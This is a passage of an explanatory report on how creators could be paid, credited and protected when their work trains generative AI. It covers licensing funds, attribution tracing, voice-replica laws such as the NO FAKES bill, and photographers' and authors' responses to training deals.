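The illustrator's income falls by a factor of 5,000 between the top row and the bottom, although the developer pays the same total. That income rises only in proportion to the fund, so at a billion works, a fund ten times larger would bring the illustrator £200. A flat fee of £100 per work would not shrink like this, but a developer who used a billion works would owe £100 billion. The developer would almost certainly license far fewer works, and most creators would get nothing.

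The fund's managers could keep payments worthwhile by requiring a minimum number of sales, paying more for longer works, or paying per person instead of per work. Each rule favours some creators over others. A minimum sales figure would exclude fan artists and many poets, while a payment per person would give a novelist with one book as much as a novelist with thirty. The managers would also have to decide whether to pay for works made with AI. Goldmedia reports that the music generator Mubert had produced 100 million tracks by July 2023, about as many as Spotify then offered. Admitting that many AI tracks on equal terms to a fund for 100 million human-made tracks would halve every musician's payment.

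Median income from books among American authors, including part-time writers, was $2,800 in 2022, according to the Authors Guild. An extra few hundred dollars a year would matter to many of them, but hardly anyone would care about £4.

### Who receives the money

Creators may also receive less than the developer pays. Suppose a developer pays £5,000 to train on a novel, and the contract gives the author half of such income, or £2,500. If the book has not yet earned back its advance, the publisher may set the £2,500 against it, and the author receives no new money. An illustrator who sold the copyright in the cover for a single fee gets nothing. Many creators don't know which position they are in. In the Authors Guild's 2023 survey, 67% of writers were unsure whether their publishing contracts or platform terms allowed AI uses of their work.

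Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the university, argued in October 2026 that AI licensing in the EU could leave creators with "little or nothing". She disputes the claim that developers must pay because creators have a human right to payment. In March 2026 the European Parliament had called widespread copying by AI providers a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko accepts that creators should share in the value of generative AI. But the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the interests of a work's author, whereas copyright often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio. EU law allows rightsholders to opt out and sell licences, which strengthens whoever owns the copyright. A label's licence income may benefit musicians,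 but the label cannot use the musicians' human rights to justify keeping that income.

Some rightsholders' organisations claim that copyright itself is a human right. Izyumenko cites the Canadian Copyright Institute, which made this claim to a United Nations copyright committee in 2020. On that view, any payment for copyright serves the right, whoever receives it. The argument is strongest where creators own their copyright or have contracts that give them a good share of the payment, and weak where they sold all their rights for a single fee.

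Izyumenko also considers two remedies and finds weaknesses in both. The first is a levy that supports culture in general. It would not depend on who owned which copyright, but it could fund theatres and festivals while the people whose works trained the model received nothing. The second is a residual right, a legal claim to payment that creators keep after transferring their copyright. This would cover an illustrator who sold the copyright in a book cover. However, someone would have to find and pay millions of people, often small amounts, and publishers might respond by offering lower upfront fees. A residual right also gives creators no say in whether the training happens.

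### Musicians against their own labels

Musicians' organisations also want that say. In June 2026 a coalition of artists', songwriters' and managers' groups published an open letter about the AI deals that record labels and music publishers were negotiating. The signatories included Britain's Ivors Academy and Featured Artists Coalition and the American Music Artists Coalition. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes two practices the coalition opposed. Labels and publishers had written to some musicians under contract to say they would include them in AI uses unless the musicians objected. New artists were finding broad AI clauses in contracts they could not negotiate.

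In the letter, the musicians accused labels and publishers of treating their own artists' silence as permission, a practice those companies have long objected to when AI developers do it. The groups demanded active consent for specific uses, a right to refuse without penalty, and a way to withdraw consent later. They also wanted every deal to state the exact percentages going to the creator, the label and the AI company, and they wanted labels to stop treating AI income as a general company asset. In Houghton's account, they did not name a percentage they would consider fair. Managers usually earn a commission on their artists' income, so the managers' groups had their own reasons to want a larger share for artists.

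Houghton includes no reply from the labels or publishers. In earlier statements, they mostly presented their interests and the artists' as the same. Michael Nash of Universal Music Group, whom Goldmedia quotes, warned in 2023 of a "wholesale theft of intellectual property from the entire creative community". Jaime Gough, who chairs the Australasian music publishers' society AMCOS, wrote in the foreword to the 2024 study that governments must protect the copyright of songwriters and composers. Both statements are about what AI developers owe the music industry, not the musicians' question of how the industry should divide the money.

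Letting labels decide has practical advantages. Suppose five people contributed to each recording, each would agree to a given AI deal with a probability of 90%, and they decide independently. All five would agree for only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the recordings. A label that needed everyone's consent would lose the other 41% of its catalogue, and a developer might pay much less for what remained. A label can also bargain for thousands of artists at once, which few musicians could do alone. But the label has no reason to pass on the better price to artists unless its contracts require it to.

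This difficulty applies only to the demand for consent. A label could publish the percentages in its AI deals without asking artists for permission or losing any recordings. Consent is also simpler for book publishers, since most books have one or two authors. MIT Press showed that a publisher can at least ask them before signing an AI deal.

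## Do creators want credit, disclosure or both?

A collecting society can pay an illustrator without the public learning the illustrator's name. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that blanket licences can provide some kinds of income, but creators build a reputation only if people know what they made. Creators ask for this recognition under names such as credit, attribution and transparency, and surveys often merge three measures that would help creators in different ways.

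Credit means attaching a creator's name to an output. A line beneath a generated picture of a lighthouse, for example, might name the illustrator whose drawing shaped it. Viewers could then look up the illustrator and perhaps commission something. Many might not bother, though. Wührl and colleagues note that people who get an answer from a chatbot may feel no need to follow the link to its source.

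Disclosure is a public record of what a developer trained a model on, and some laws now require a summary version. The illustrator could search a full record for the lighthouse drawing and, if it was there, object, ask for a fee or sue. A full record would also help the many ALCS members who did not know whether anyone had trained a model on their work. It would not bring the illustrator new customers, because hardly anyone browses a list of a billion images.

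Labels that mark works as human-made or AI-made help buyers who want hand-drawn illustrations find them. Illustrators could therefore benefit from labels even if no developer had ever used their work. The labels don't credit anyone or disclose training data.

Adobe, which sells design software, asked 2,002 American creative workers about several of these measures for its *AI and the Creative Frontier Study* (2024). About 89% wanted exhibitions and marketplaces to label AI-generated content, and 91% said they would use a tool that attached verifiable attribution to their work. Such a tool would put creators' names on their own work so that people online could tell where it came from, so the 91% does not measure demand for credit from AI developers. Adobe also had a product to promote, since it announced an app of this kind on the same day as the results. Its respondents came from an opt-in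 panel.

Disclosure has wide support when researchers ask about it separately. Of the 252 US artists in the data that Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reused, 81% thought developers should have to disclose their training images in detail. Far fewer chose any form of payment as fair.

### What 20 creative professionals said

Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each. They found participants through acquaintances and the freelancing site Fiverr. The average age was 29, and 12 of the 20 were company employees. All 20 wanted compensation if someone trained a model on their work, and almost all wanted the chance to consent.

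Only some creators wanted credit for contributing to a model, and they did not settle whether their names should appear under each output or in a list of sources. Others saw little use in credit. One freelance writer preferred to stay anonymous because nobody would know their name anyway, but thought famous writers might feel differently. A software engineer said any credit should go to their employer.

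Participants also described problems with consent. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training while AI tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant if a model could learn enough from the code to threaten future jobs. One-time permission would not allow for that change of mind, so Kyi and colleagues recommend asking again as the technology advances. Another engineer said employees could not really refuse because the company owned their code.

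Many employees thought their salary was enough compensation for training on their work, but only while they remained at the company. Payment mattered less for work that people cared about personally. One product designer did not mind a company training on designs made for work, but would be "mad" if it did the same with personal projects.

Some complaints had nothing to do with training data. A freelance graphic designer who pays for an image library found it slow to search because so many AI pictures there passed as human-made. A writer on Fiverr had received fewer orders since AI arrived and said that many self-described writers there just used AI. Consent, credit and compensation for training would not solve either problem. Participants suggested badges and filters that separate human work from AI work. The graphic designer also wanted AI companies to state that their models use existing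 work from the internet that may belong to someone else. That would be very weak disclosure, since it would not help an illustrator find out whether a particular drawing had been used.

### How much is a name worth?

Interviews can show why people want credit, but not how much money they would give up for it. Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias (2025) measured this in *The price of creativity* with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2020 they surveyed 718 members of the British public, along with 268 British and 278 American professionals in creative sectors such as entertainment, design and architecture.

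Participants imagined that they were landscape photographers and described a landscape photo they had taken. In the scenario that Kantorowicz and colleagues gave them, the makers of a travel guidebook wanted to print the photo and buy further rights in it for 30 years. Participants saw six pairs of contracts and had to choose one from each pair. The contracts varied in five ways:

- the price, which was £25 or £50 for British participants
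- whether the buyer could use the photo without naming the photographer
- whether the buyer could issue copies of it
- whether the buyer could reproduce it in any medium
- whether the buyer could make new works based on it

The five features had two settings each, giving 32 possible contracts. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure the effect of one by comparing how often people chose contracts with each of its settings. Participants from the British public chose a £50 contract almost 57% of the time and a £25 contract around 43% of the time, so the lower payment made a contract roughly 13 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Giving up credit had a similar effect. On average, these participants were indifferent between £25 with their name and £50 without it, so they valued credit at about £25.

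Giving up credit made British professionals 17 points less likely to choose a contract, and the lower price made them 13 points less likely, but they too were indifferent between credit at the lower price and the higher price without credit. American professionals leaned towards the higher price without credit, but this was only marginally significant. Credit mattered more than any of the three economic rights in all the groups.

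These averages may hide people who would not sell their credit at any price, because participants had to accept one contract from every pair. Kantorowicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bechtold and Engel (2017), which gave participants an incentive to answer truthfully. Only 39% of the Americans and 25% of the Europeans were willing to trade the right of attribution, and they demanded substantial compensation. Only 30% of the Americans and 13% of the Europeans would trade the right of integrity, which lets authors object to changes to their work.

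The £25 figure does not apply directly to AI. A guidebook credit refers to one photo, and a reader who likes the photo can look for the photographer. A name among a billion others in a list of training data would bring much less recognition and is probably worth less. The contract term closest to generative AI was the right to make new works from the photo, but a guidebook publisher would be unlikely to use it to produce thousands of competing landscapes a day. The contracts were also hypothetical, and participants chose between them two years before ChatGPT came out. The experiment still suggests that people value credit separately from money, so a developer that leaves out creators' names may have to pay them more.

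### Why it is hard to trace an output

A developer can't credit the right illustrator without knowing whose work shaped a particular generated picture. A trained model contains no record of this, because each drawing in the training data slightly adjusted many of the same numbers.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in a chatbot's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in about 4.5 seconds. The tool needs access to all the training data, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or a citation for it.

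Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables and functions made OLMoTrace much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Exact matching would also find nothing in a picture that borrows only an illustrator's style. Looser measures of resemblance could detect the borrowing, but they might credit the wrong person if several illustrators draw lighthouses in similar ways.

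Other methods try to estimate how much each work influenced the output. Retraining the model without each work would take too much computation, so researchers use a shortcut called an influence function. It compares the direction in which training on the work would change the model's parameters with the direction that would make the output more likely, and gives the work a high score if the two agree. The score is g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(work), where each g is a direction and H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to changes in some parameters than in others.

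Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores pick out the right texts. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences. With the best method, at most 35% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Many others mentioned only one part but may still have helped the model learn the fact. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% on one. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on these scores could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

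Some methods for tracing generated music to training tracks pick almost the same tracks whatever the model generates. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) found in *ARIA* that, in the worst case, the scores for different outputs had an average correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean that the output made no difference. A few musicians would get the credit for everything. Other methods gave more varied results, but these were not necessarily right. Researchers could check four methods on a smaller model by retraining it on parts of the data, and the best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the results.

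Such checks take a lot of computation even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to retrain models and check which sentences had taught them certain grammatical patterns. Those models were trained on at most 100 million tokens, and OLMoTrace searches at least 46,000 times as many.

### Systems that record their sources

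A system that retrieves documents before it writes can name them much more easily. If a chatbot fetches four articles to answer a question about lighthouse keepers, it already has their addresses and can display them. This may suit academics, who in Wührl and colleagues' example might let such systems use their papers for free in return for citations. But the chatbot can misrepresent an article, and the citation then links a journalist's name to a claim the journalist never made. The list of sources also omits the works used to train the model.

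Music generators can keep similar records. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MixAudio, a generator from Neutune, the company that employs nearly all of the researchers. A user supplies a reference recording for each instrumental part, and the system logs which recordings it used. To check that the recordings affected the output, the researchers replaced one and generated the part again. The part's similarity in timbre, or tone colour, to the original reference recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level for unrelated music. The log could therefore support credit for the musicians on the reference recordings, but not for those whose music trained the model.

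Disclosure would also cover the training music, and it requires good records but not tracing. Even so, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that only a minority of systems document the sources and licences of their training data.

### Creators who don't want their names on AI output

Some creators would refuse credit even if tracing worked perfectly, because they fear it would connect them to uses and effects they could not control. A product designer told Kyi and colleagues that it would be infuriating if a far-right group generated images with a model trained on the designer's work. An industrial designer worried about sharing responsibility for unforeseen effects, and mentioned the inventor of Keurig coffee machines, who came to regret the waste the machines produced.

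Such refusals may be common among professional artists. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports a survey of 378 of them, in which 99% disliked generative AI and 92% disliked it strongly. The researchers recruited some participants through convention flyers and artists they trusted, which may have attracted critics of AI. Few of these artists would probably like seeing their names under AI pictures, though an artist can dislike AI and still want credit.

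A name on AI output can also mislead the public. In January 2026 the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify. Someone had uploaded them under her name without her consent. Han and colleagues report that the songs kept reappearing despite weeks of complaints.

Kyi and colleagues explain that authors' moral rights in France and Germany also include the right to publish anonymously. A rule for AI could likewise let creators choose whether to be named. Disclosure conflicts less than credit does with a wish to stay out of AI, because a training record shows only that the developer used a drawing, without suggesting that the illustrator helped make later pictures. Illustrators who refused to allow training also need such a record to check whether developers complied.

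## What protection do creators want against imitation?

The fake covers on Spotify harmed Murphy Campbell because listeners could take them for her own recordings. Imitation may also harm an artist without deceiving anyone. If a stranger uses an image generator to make new lighthouse pictures in an illustrator's style and sells them under the stranger's own name, the illustrator may lose commissions to someone who can produce a hundred pictures in an afternoon. Creators complain about both kinds of imitation, but lawmakers have so far responded almost entirely to the copying of voices and faces.

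### Why the law treats a voice and a style differently

Copyright protects a drawing but not its style. If one artist could own thick-outlined watercolour lighthouses, later artists would need permission to paint them, even if they had arrived at the style independently. The first artist probably learned parts of the style from someone else. A voice or a face is different because it identifies a person. Other singers can make music without sounding exactly like Campbell, and an exact copy of her voice can mislead her audience or make her appear to say things she never said.

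Copyright does not protect voices either, however. Suppose someone in Britain clones a session singer's voice and has it perform a new song. According to the UK government, which reviewed the law in its March 2026 report, the singer's options would be poor:

- Copyright covers recordings that contain the voice, and the producer is usually the first owner. The clone infringes only if it reproduces a substantial part of an existing work.
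- Performers' rights cover recordings of the singer's actual performances, and the new song contains none.
- A trade mark could cover a clip of the singer performing particular words, but not the voice in general.
- Passing off, a claim against traders who present their goods as someone else's, requires a business reputation, a misleading presentation and damage. A star might meet this test, but a session singer probably would not.

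No British court has yet applied passing off to a digital replica. A passing-off claim might also fail if the uploader labelled the song as AI-generated. Data protection law may sometimes help, but performers' organisations complained to the government that nobody enforces it properly.

Most American states have a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness. Its strength varies by state, and there is no federal equivalent.

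### What performers have asked for

Performers mostly want control over replicas, not a ban on them. Replica technology can dub actors into other languages in their own voices or make them look younger, as it did for Harrison Ford in an Indiana Jones film. Creators' representatives told the UK government that replicas could be a commercial opportunity, particularly for famous actors and musicians. Less famous performers have more reason to worry that a replica will replace them.

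Performers' main fear is that a company will record them once and use the result forever. According to The Stage, *Brave New World*, a 2026 report by several British arts organisations, says that performers' voices and faces can be reused indefinitely without further consent, control or payment. Equity, the British performers' union, told the government that companies were relying on unfavourable contract terms from before the AI era to justify new uses. An actor who signed over "all rights in all media" in 2005 probably did not have a synthetic double in mind.

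In late 2025, Equity balloted members who work in film and television on refusing digital scanning, in which cameras record an actor's face and body in enough detail to build a replica. Members said almost unanimously that they were prepared to take industrial action for better protection from AI, according to The Stage. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary survey because members knew that the union might act on the result. But voting is still less risky than refusing a scan, because an actor who refuses alone may lose the part to someone who accepts. A whole cast that refuses is much harder to replace. The vote is therefore better evidence of support for collective action than of what an individual actor would do on set.

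The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in 2023 and won an agreement that requires film and television producers to get an actor's consent to a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. If the replica appears in scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed for the same film, the producer must pay the actor for the days the work would have taken. The agreement covers employers who negotiate with the union, but not a stranger who clones an actor's voice at home, which is partly why Equity and other groups want new legal rights.

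Warner Music Group and Sony Music told the UK government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services, and that requests to remove them had mixed success. In 2023, one song with imitations of Drake and The Weeknd drew more than nine million views and streams before it was removed.

### Agreement on the problem, not the remedy

In a consultation, the British government asked whether its proposals on copyright and transparency would give people enough control over their voice and image. The most common theme in the answers was that they would not. Many respondents wanted stronger legal protection, but the government found no consensus on what form it should take or whom it should cover. The government does not report how many respondents held each position, and many responses to the wider consultation followed template letters, so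 the answers are better evidence of what people disagree about than of how many are on each side.

One disagreement is over what legal form the protection should take. Equity wanted image rights together with stronger performers' rights and moral rights. The Council of Music Makers, which represents several groups of music creators, supported a separate digital replica right. Others preferred a general personality right, which had the most support in the government's later meetings with industry representatives. A personality right could cover both an actor and a teacher whose pupils make a fake video, whereas an amendment to performers' rights would help only the actor.

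Respondents also disagreed about whether people should be able to transfer the right. Some performers wanted control that nobody could take from them by contract, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted a transferable right. Such a right may be worth little to an unknown singer, because a label can demand it as a condition of the first record deal. The singer would then need the label's permission to license their own voice. But a label that owns the right can pursue thousands of clones without asking each artist to sue. The same conflict appears in the musicians' open letter about AI deals.

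Film and television producers and technology companies generally thought existing law was sufficient if enforced. Some respondents wanted the users who make unauthorised replicas to be liable, not the developers of the tools. Developers would benefit from that rule, but it also has a practical justification because the same voice software can help people who have lost the ability to speak. Its weakness is that anonymous users are difficult to find and may be unable to pay damages.

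The government has not chosen between these positions. It proposes to explore several options, including a personality right.

### Three laws compared

American and Danish legislators have gone further. The main federal proposal in the United States is the NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) bill. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already extends the state's publicity law to AI imitations of voices. Denmark proposes to add likeness protection to its law on neighbouring rights, which protect performers and producers.

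| | NO FAKES bill | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Danish bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026, blocked on the Senate floor in September | In force since July 2024 | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Who holds the right | Every individual, then their heirs | Every individual, then their heirs | Performers and the general public |
| How long it lasts | Life plus 10 years, renewable up to 70 years after death | Life plus 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues | Until 50 years after death, in a 2025 draft |
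| What remains allowed | News, some documentary uses, commentary, satire and parody | News, criticism, satire and parody, where the US Constitution protects them | Satire, parody and political or social criticism, with a limit for dangerous misinformation |

Performers who fear signing away their voices would fare worst in Tennessee, where people can freely assign the right. The NO FAKES text that the committee sent to the full US Senate forbids any such transfer during a person's life, even through bankruptcy. People may still license their replicas, but a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and last no more than ten years. A child's licence may last no more than five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval. The US Copyright Office had recommended a similar compromise, in which people could license the right but not assign it, in a passage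 quoted by Authors Alliance, an American group for writers who want to reach wide audiences.

The bill also addresses the labels' practical argument by letting a company with an exclusive recording contract sue over a clone of its artist's voice, while the artist keeps the right to that voice.

A ten-year limit protects creators less than it seems to, however, because a licensee that keeps to the original terms may go on selling what it made before the licence ended. If a narrator licenses a voice replica to an audiobook publisher from 2027 to 2037, and the publisher generates 200 books in the final year, the narrator can refuse a new licence but will then be competing with 200 recordings in the same voice. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made this objection to an earlier version of the bill in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses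 Danger of Our Losing Control*. She also warned, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* reports, that replicas could appear in pornography or do things that the person never realised they had authorised. The requirement for a reasonably specific description is supposed to prevent this, but its value will depend on how strictly courts interpret "reasonably".

Union agreements that address replicas are exempt from the bill's limits on licences. This may help actors with a strong union, because the union can negotiate for pay, which the bill does not set. But if the union bargains badly, the exemption could leave them with weaker terms than the bill would otherwise require. The bill also would not resolve Equity's complaint about old contracts, because, as introduced in May, it applied only to conduct under licences signed after it became law.

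After a performer's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could then renew it every five years, up to a limit of 70 years, if they showed that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. Keeping an old recording on sale would be enough, so a popular singer's estate could easily hold the right for the full 70 years, while a forgotten actor's heirs would lose it after ten. The Copyright Office had recommended protection only during a person's lifetime.

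The bill covers people who publish unauthorised replicas and makers of tools designed mainly to imitate a particular person. An individual who publishes a replica knowing that it is unauthorised would owe at least $5,000 per work, even if it was labelled as AI-generated. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The maker of an app advertised as a Drake voice generator would be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose music model would not be liable just because users can make it sound like Drake. The rule would therefore do little for performers who want developers to prevent their models from imitating them.

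The Senate has not yet passed the bill. Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES* reports that the Judiciary Committee passed it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, although three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns. One of them, Ted Cruz, blocked it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). A single senator can block a bill this way only when its supporters try to skip the normal procedure, so the Senate could still vote on this one.

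Denmark may act sooner. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes the law can take effect at the new year and wants technology companies to remove illegal replicas quickly. Someone turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent. As the UK government described it in March, the Danish plan would give performers a right over replicas of their performances and the general public a separate right. It therefore avoids having to choose between the two groups, a question that divided British respondents. Both would be neighbouring rights. Performers often sign their existing neighbouring rights over to producers, so the rules on transferring the new ones will be important.

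### The free-expression objection

A law against realistic imitation can also cover a comedian's fake interview with a president or a documentary that recreates a lost speech. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American film and television studios, told the British government that even a carefully limited law "risks inadvertently chilling" free expression. Studios have a commercial interest in depicting real people without paying for permission, but their argument does not depend on it. Sheffner (2024), in testimony for the film industry to a US Senate committee, explained that exemptions have to be in the law itself. Otherwise a film-maker must raise free speech as a defence in each lawsuit, and the cost alone may stop the film.

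The NO FAKES bill has such exemptions, and so does state law. A draft of California's law on replicas of dead people let heirs claim at least $10,000 but exempted news, criticism, satire and parody protected by the Constitution. Critics of NO FAKES worry more about what happens before a case reaches court. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms.

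A comedian might post a parody video of a politician ten days before an election, and the politician might send the platform a notice claiming that it is an unauthorised replica. To keep its legal protection, the platform has to remove the video as soon as it practically can and block later uploads of identical copies. The comedian may object, but must provide a notarised signature and a statement under penalty of perjury, and agree to be sued in a federal court. Even if the parody was lawful, the platform may restore it only after at least 14 days, when the election is over.

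The sponsors reply that they have already strengthened the safeguards. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, cites exclusions based on constitutional protections and the new procedure for objecting to a removal. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by the law firm Manatt, calls this procedure the most significant change in the 2026 version, because earlier versions gave people no formal way to contest the removal of their posts. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or fails to consider the exemptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000.

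That penalty should discourage some false claims, but it applies only to the person who complains. A platform usually risks nothing by wrongly removing a parody but could owe a large payment for wrongly leaving a replica up, so most platforms will remove material before checking the complaint. Existing exemptions already cover the parody, so a faster way to restore political speech would answer the objection better than more exemptions.

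Some people worry instead that the exemptions are too broad. A commentator at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School noted that, in an earlier version of the bill, only the exemption for documentaries and biographies disappears when a replica falsely appears authentic. The committee's text keeps this arrangement, so a satirist's replica can qualify for an exemption even if viewers think it is real, as long as a court accepts that it is genuine satire. The Danish bill would allow satire, parody and criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). This would give victims of convincing fakes more help, but someone would have to decide when a joke is dangerous enough to lose protection.

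### Artists and writers who want more than likeness rights

None of these laws would help the illustrator whose style a stranger copies. NO FAKES covers only a highly realistic voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify, and a picture of a lighthouse in the illustrator's style contains neither.

In the British consultation, authors and visual artists in particular raised concerns about style, mostly about prompts that ask for work "in the style of" a named person. The Association of Photographers said that a user could generate "hundreds of mimicked references" and exploit them commercially. It also objected that such prompts make the user complicit in laundering data taken without the artist's consent. A licence might meet this second complaint, which is partly about training, but users could still exploit imitations commercially even if the developer had paid for every photograph.

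Control over imitation also seems to affect whether writers will license their work. Far more writers refused the offer in the Authors Guild's 2023 survey when it didn't include control over outputs. That control covered more than style, though, so the survey can't show how much of the increase in refusals was about imitation. Some of the American artists surveyed that year thought AI pictures in an artist's style should belong to that artist, but this is different from wanting to prevent imitations, since an artist who owned them might be happy to sell them.

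Creators' representatives disagree about whether the law should protect style. *Brave New World* calls for personality rights that protect a person's "distinctive creative identity" as well as name, likeness and performance. Some members of a working group convened by the UK government wanted a new right to cover AI material in the style of well-known creators and performers. Others considered style a separate issue from replicas, with different legal problems.

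One of those problems is proof. A court can compare a cloned voice with the singer's own, but to protect an illustrator's style it would have to decide which features of the work are distinctive enough to own. Famous artists could most easily show that their style is distinctive, though they probably need the protection least. An illustrator with a common style might even face claims from better-known artists. The free-expression objection is also stronger for style than for voice, because a broad style right would restrict human artists who learn by imitation.

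A narrower rule could apply only to AI systems, and only when a user asks for a living artist by name. It would not restrict human artists or require courts to define a style, and some developers already refuse such requests. But it would be easy to avoid. A user could describe the thick outlines and pale washes without naming the illustrator, or adapt a model to the illustrator's portfolio and leave the name out of the prompt. The rule would still stop developers and sellers from using an artist's name to attract customers for the imitations, which is the part of the complaint closest to impersonation.

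## What do creators do when the choice is real?

Few creators have had a real choice about AI training, because developers seldom asked them. A novelist who says in a survey that they would opt out or sell a licence is mostly guessing. Three episodes provide evidence of what creators did when they had a choice. The stock photo site Unsplash released some photographers' pictures for AI training in 2020, and those photographers could respond by uploading less or leaving. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors money for permission to license their books. In early 2026 authors and publishers could claim a share of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay over pirated books, or decline it and keep the right to sue.

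### Photographers on Unsplash

Photographers who post on Unsplash let other people use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 images by some of its photographers for training commercial AI systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared what these photographers did next with what the others did. The May 2025 revision, *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, estimates that photographers in the dataset uploaded about 1.1 fewer pictures a month, a fall of nearly 40% from a starting point of 2.9.

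The comparison group matters because photographers may have uploaded less after mid-2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cancelled travel. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the change among photographers in the dataset. If monthly uploads had fallen by 1.4 among photographers in the dataset, from 2.9 to 1.5, and by 0.3 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 uploads a month.

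This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the dataset. Nobody can observe that, but the two groups did behave similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary by Esade, a business school that employs one of the researchers. The method also assumes that the dataset affected only the people in it. Photographers outside it may have cut back too because they worried that they would be next, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

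A different problem could make the estimate too large. Photographers with many pictures on the site were more likely to be in the dataset, so the two groups may have started at different levels. Suppose the photographers in the dataset began with 2.9 uploads a month and the others with 0.7, and both groups gradually lost interest and halved their uploads. The first group would lose 1.45 uploads and the second 0.35. Difference-in-differences would attribute the gap of 1.1 to the dataset, even though the dataset had no effect. A model that compares percentage changes would avoid this mistake. Peukert and colleagues report such a model in an appendix, a Poisson regression that shows no significant effect across all users. The photographers may still have reacted, but the 40% figure is less secure than summaries of the study suggest.

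Some of the other results do suggest a real reaction. The drop grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and many more people learned about image generators. The same photographers' activity on Instagram did not change significantly, so they had probably not lost interest in photography or moved their pictures there. Professionals cut back more than casual contributors, and people with more pictures in the dataset cut back more than people with fewer, although both groups may just have been uploading more to begin with.

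Few photographers left because of the dataset. Being in it raised the chance that a photographer would close their account by less than one percentage point. Closing an account means giving up an audience, while photographers lose almost nothing by uploading less. Anyone who counted only closed accounts would have concluded that photographers hardly minded being in the dataset.

Photographers in the dataset were also about three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. Some may have joined for that protection and others for the income, but the study cannot separate the two motives. Unsplash may also have favoured the same skilled photographers for both the dataset and the paid service.

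The researchers did not ask the photographers for their reasons. The photographers had been giving their pictures away, so they can't have wanted payment for every use. They may have felt like the American artists who told Lovato and colleagues that they needed no payment as long as for-profit companies did not profit. The experiment can show at most how photographers reacted to a decision Unsplash had already made, not how many would have agreed if the site had asked first or offered to pay.

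The reaction also hurts developers. Esade reports an estimate that, over three years, the release made new images on the site about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive.

### The HarperCollins offer

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest American trade publishers to license books for AI training, and it asked its authors whether they wanted to take part. Publishers Weekly reported that an AI company would pay $5,000 a title to train on selected older non-fiction books for three years, and that authors who agreed would get half. The AI company promised to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated books. HarperCollins did not name the company, but eWeek cites a Bloomberg report that it was Microsoft.

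HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, and those who declined would stay out of the dataset and receive nothing. The Authors Guild commended HarperCollins for seeking permission through a separate agreement, which meant that the publisher could not set the author's share against an unearned advance. The Guild's head, Mary Rasenberger, pointed out that some authors have ten titles with the publisher, which could have earned them $25,000.

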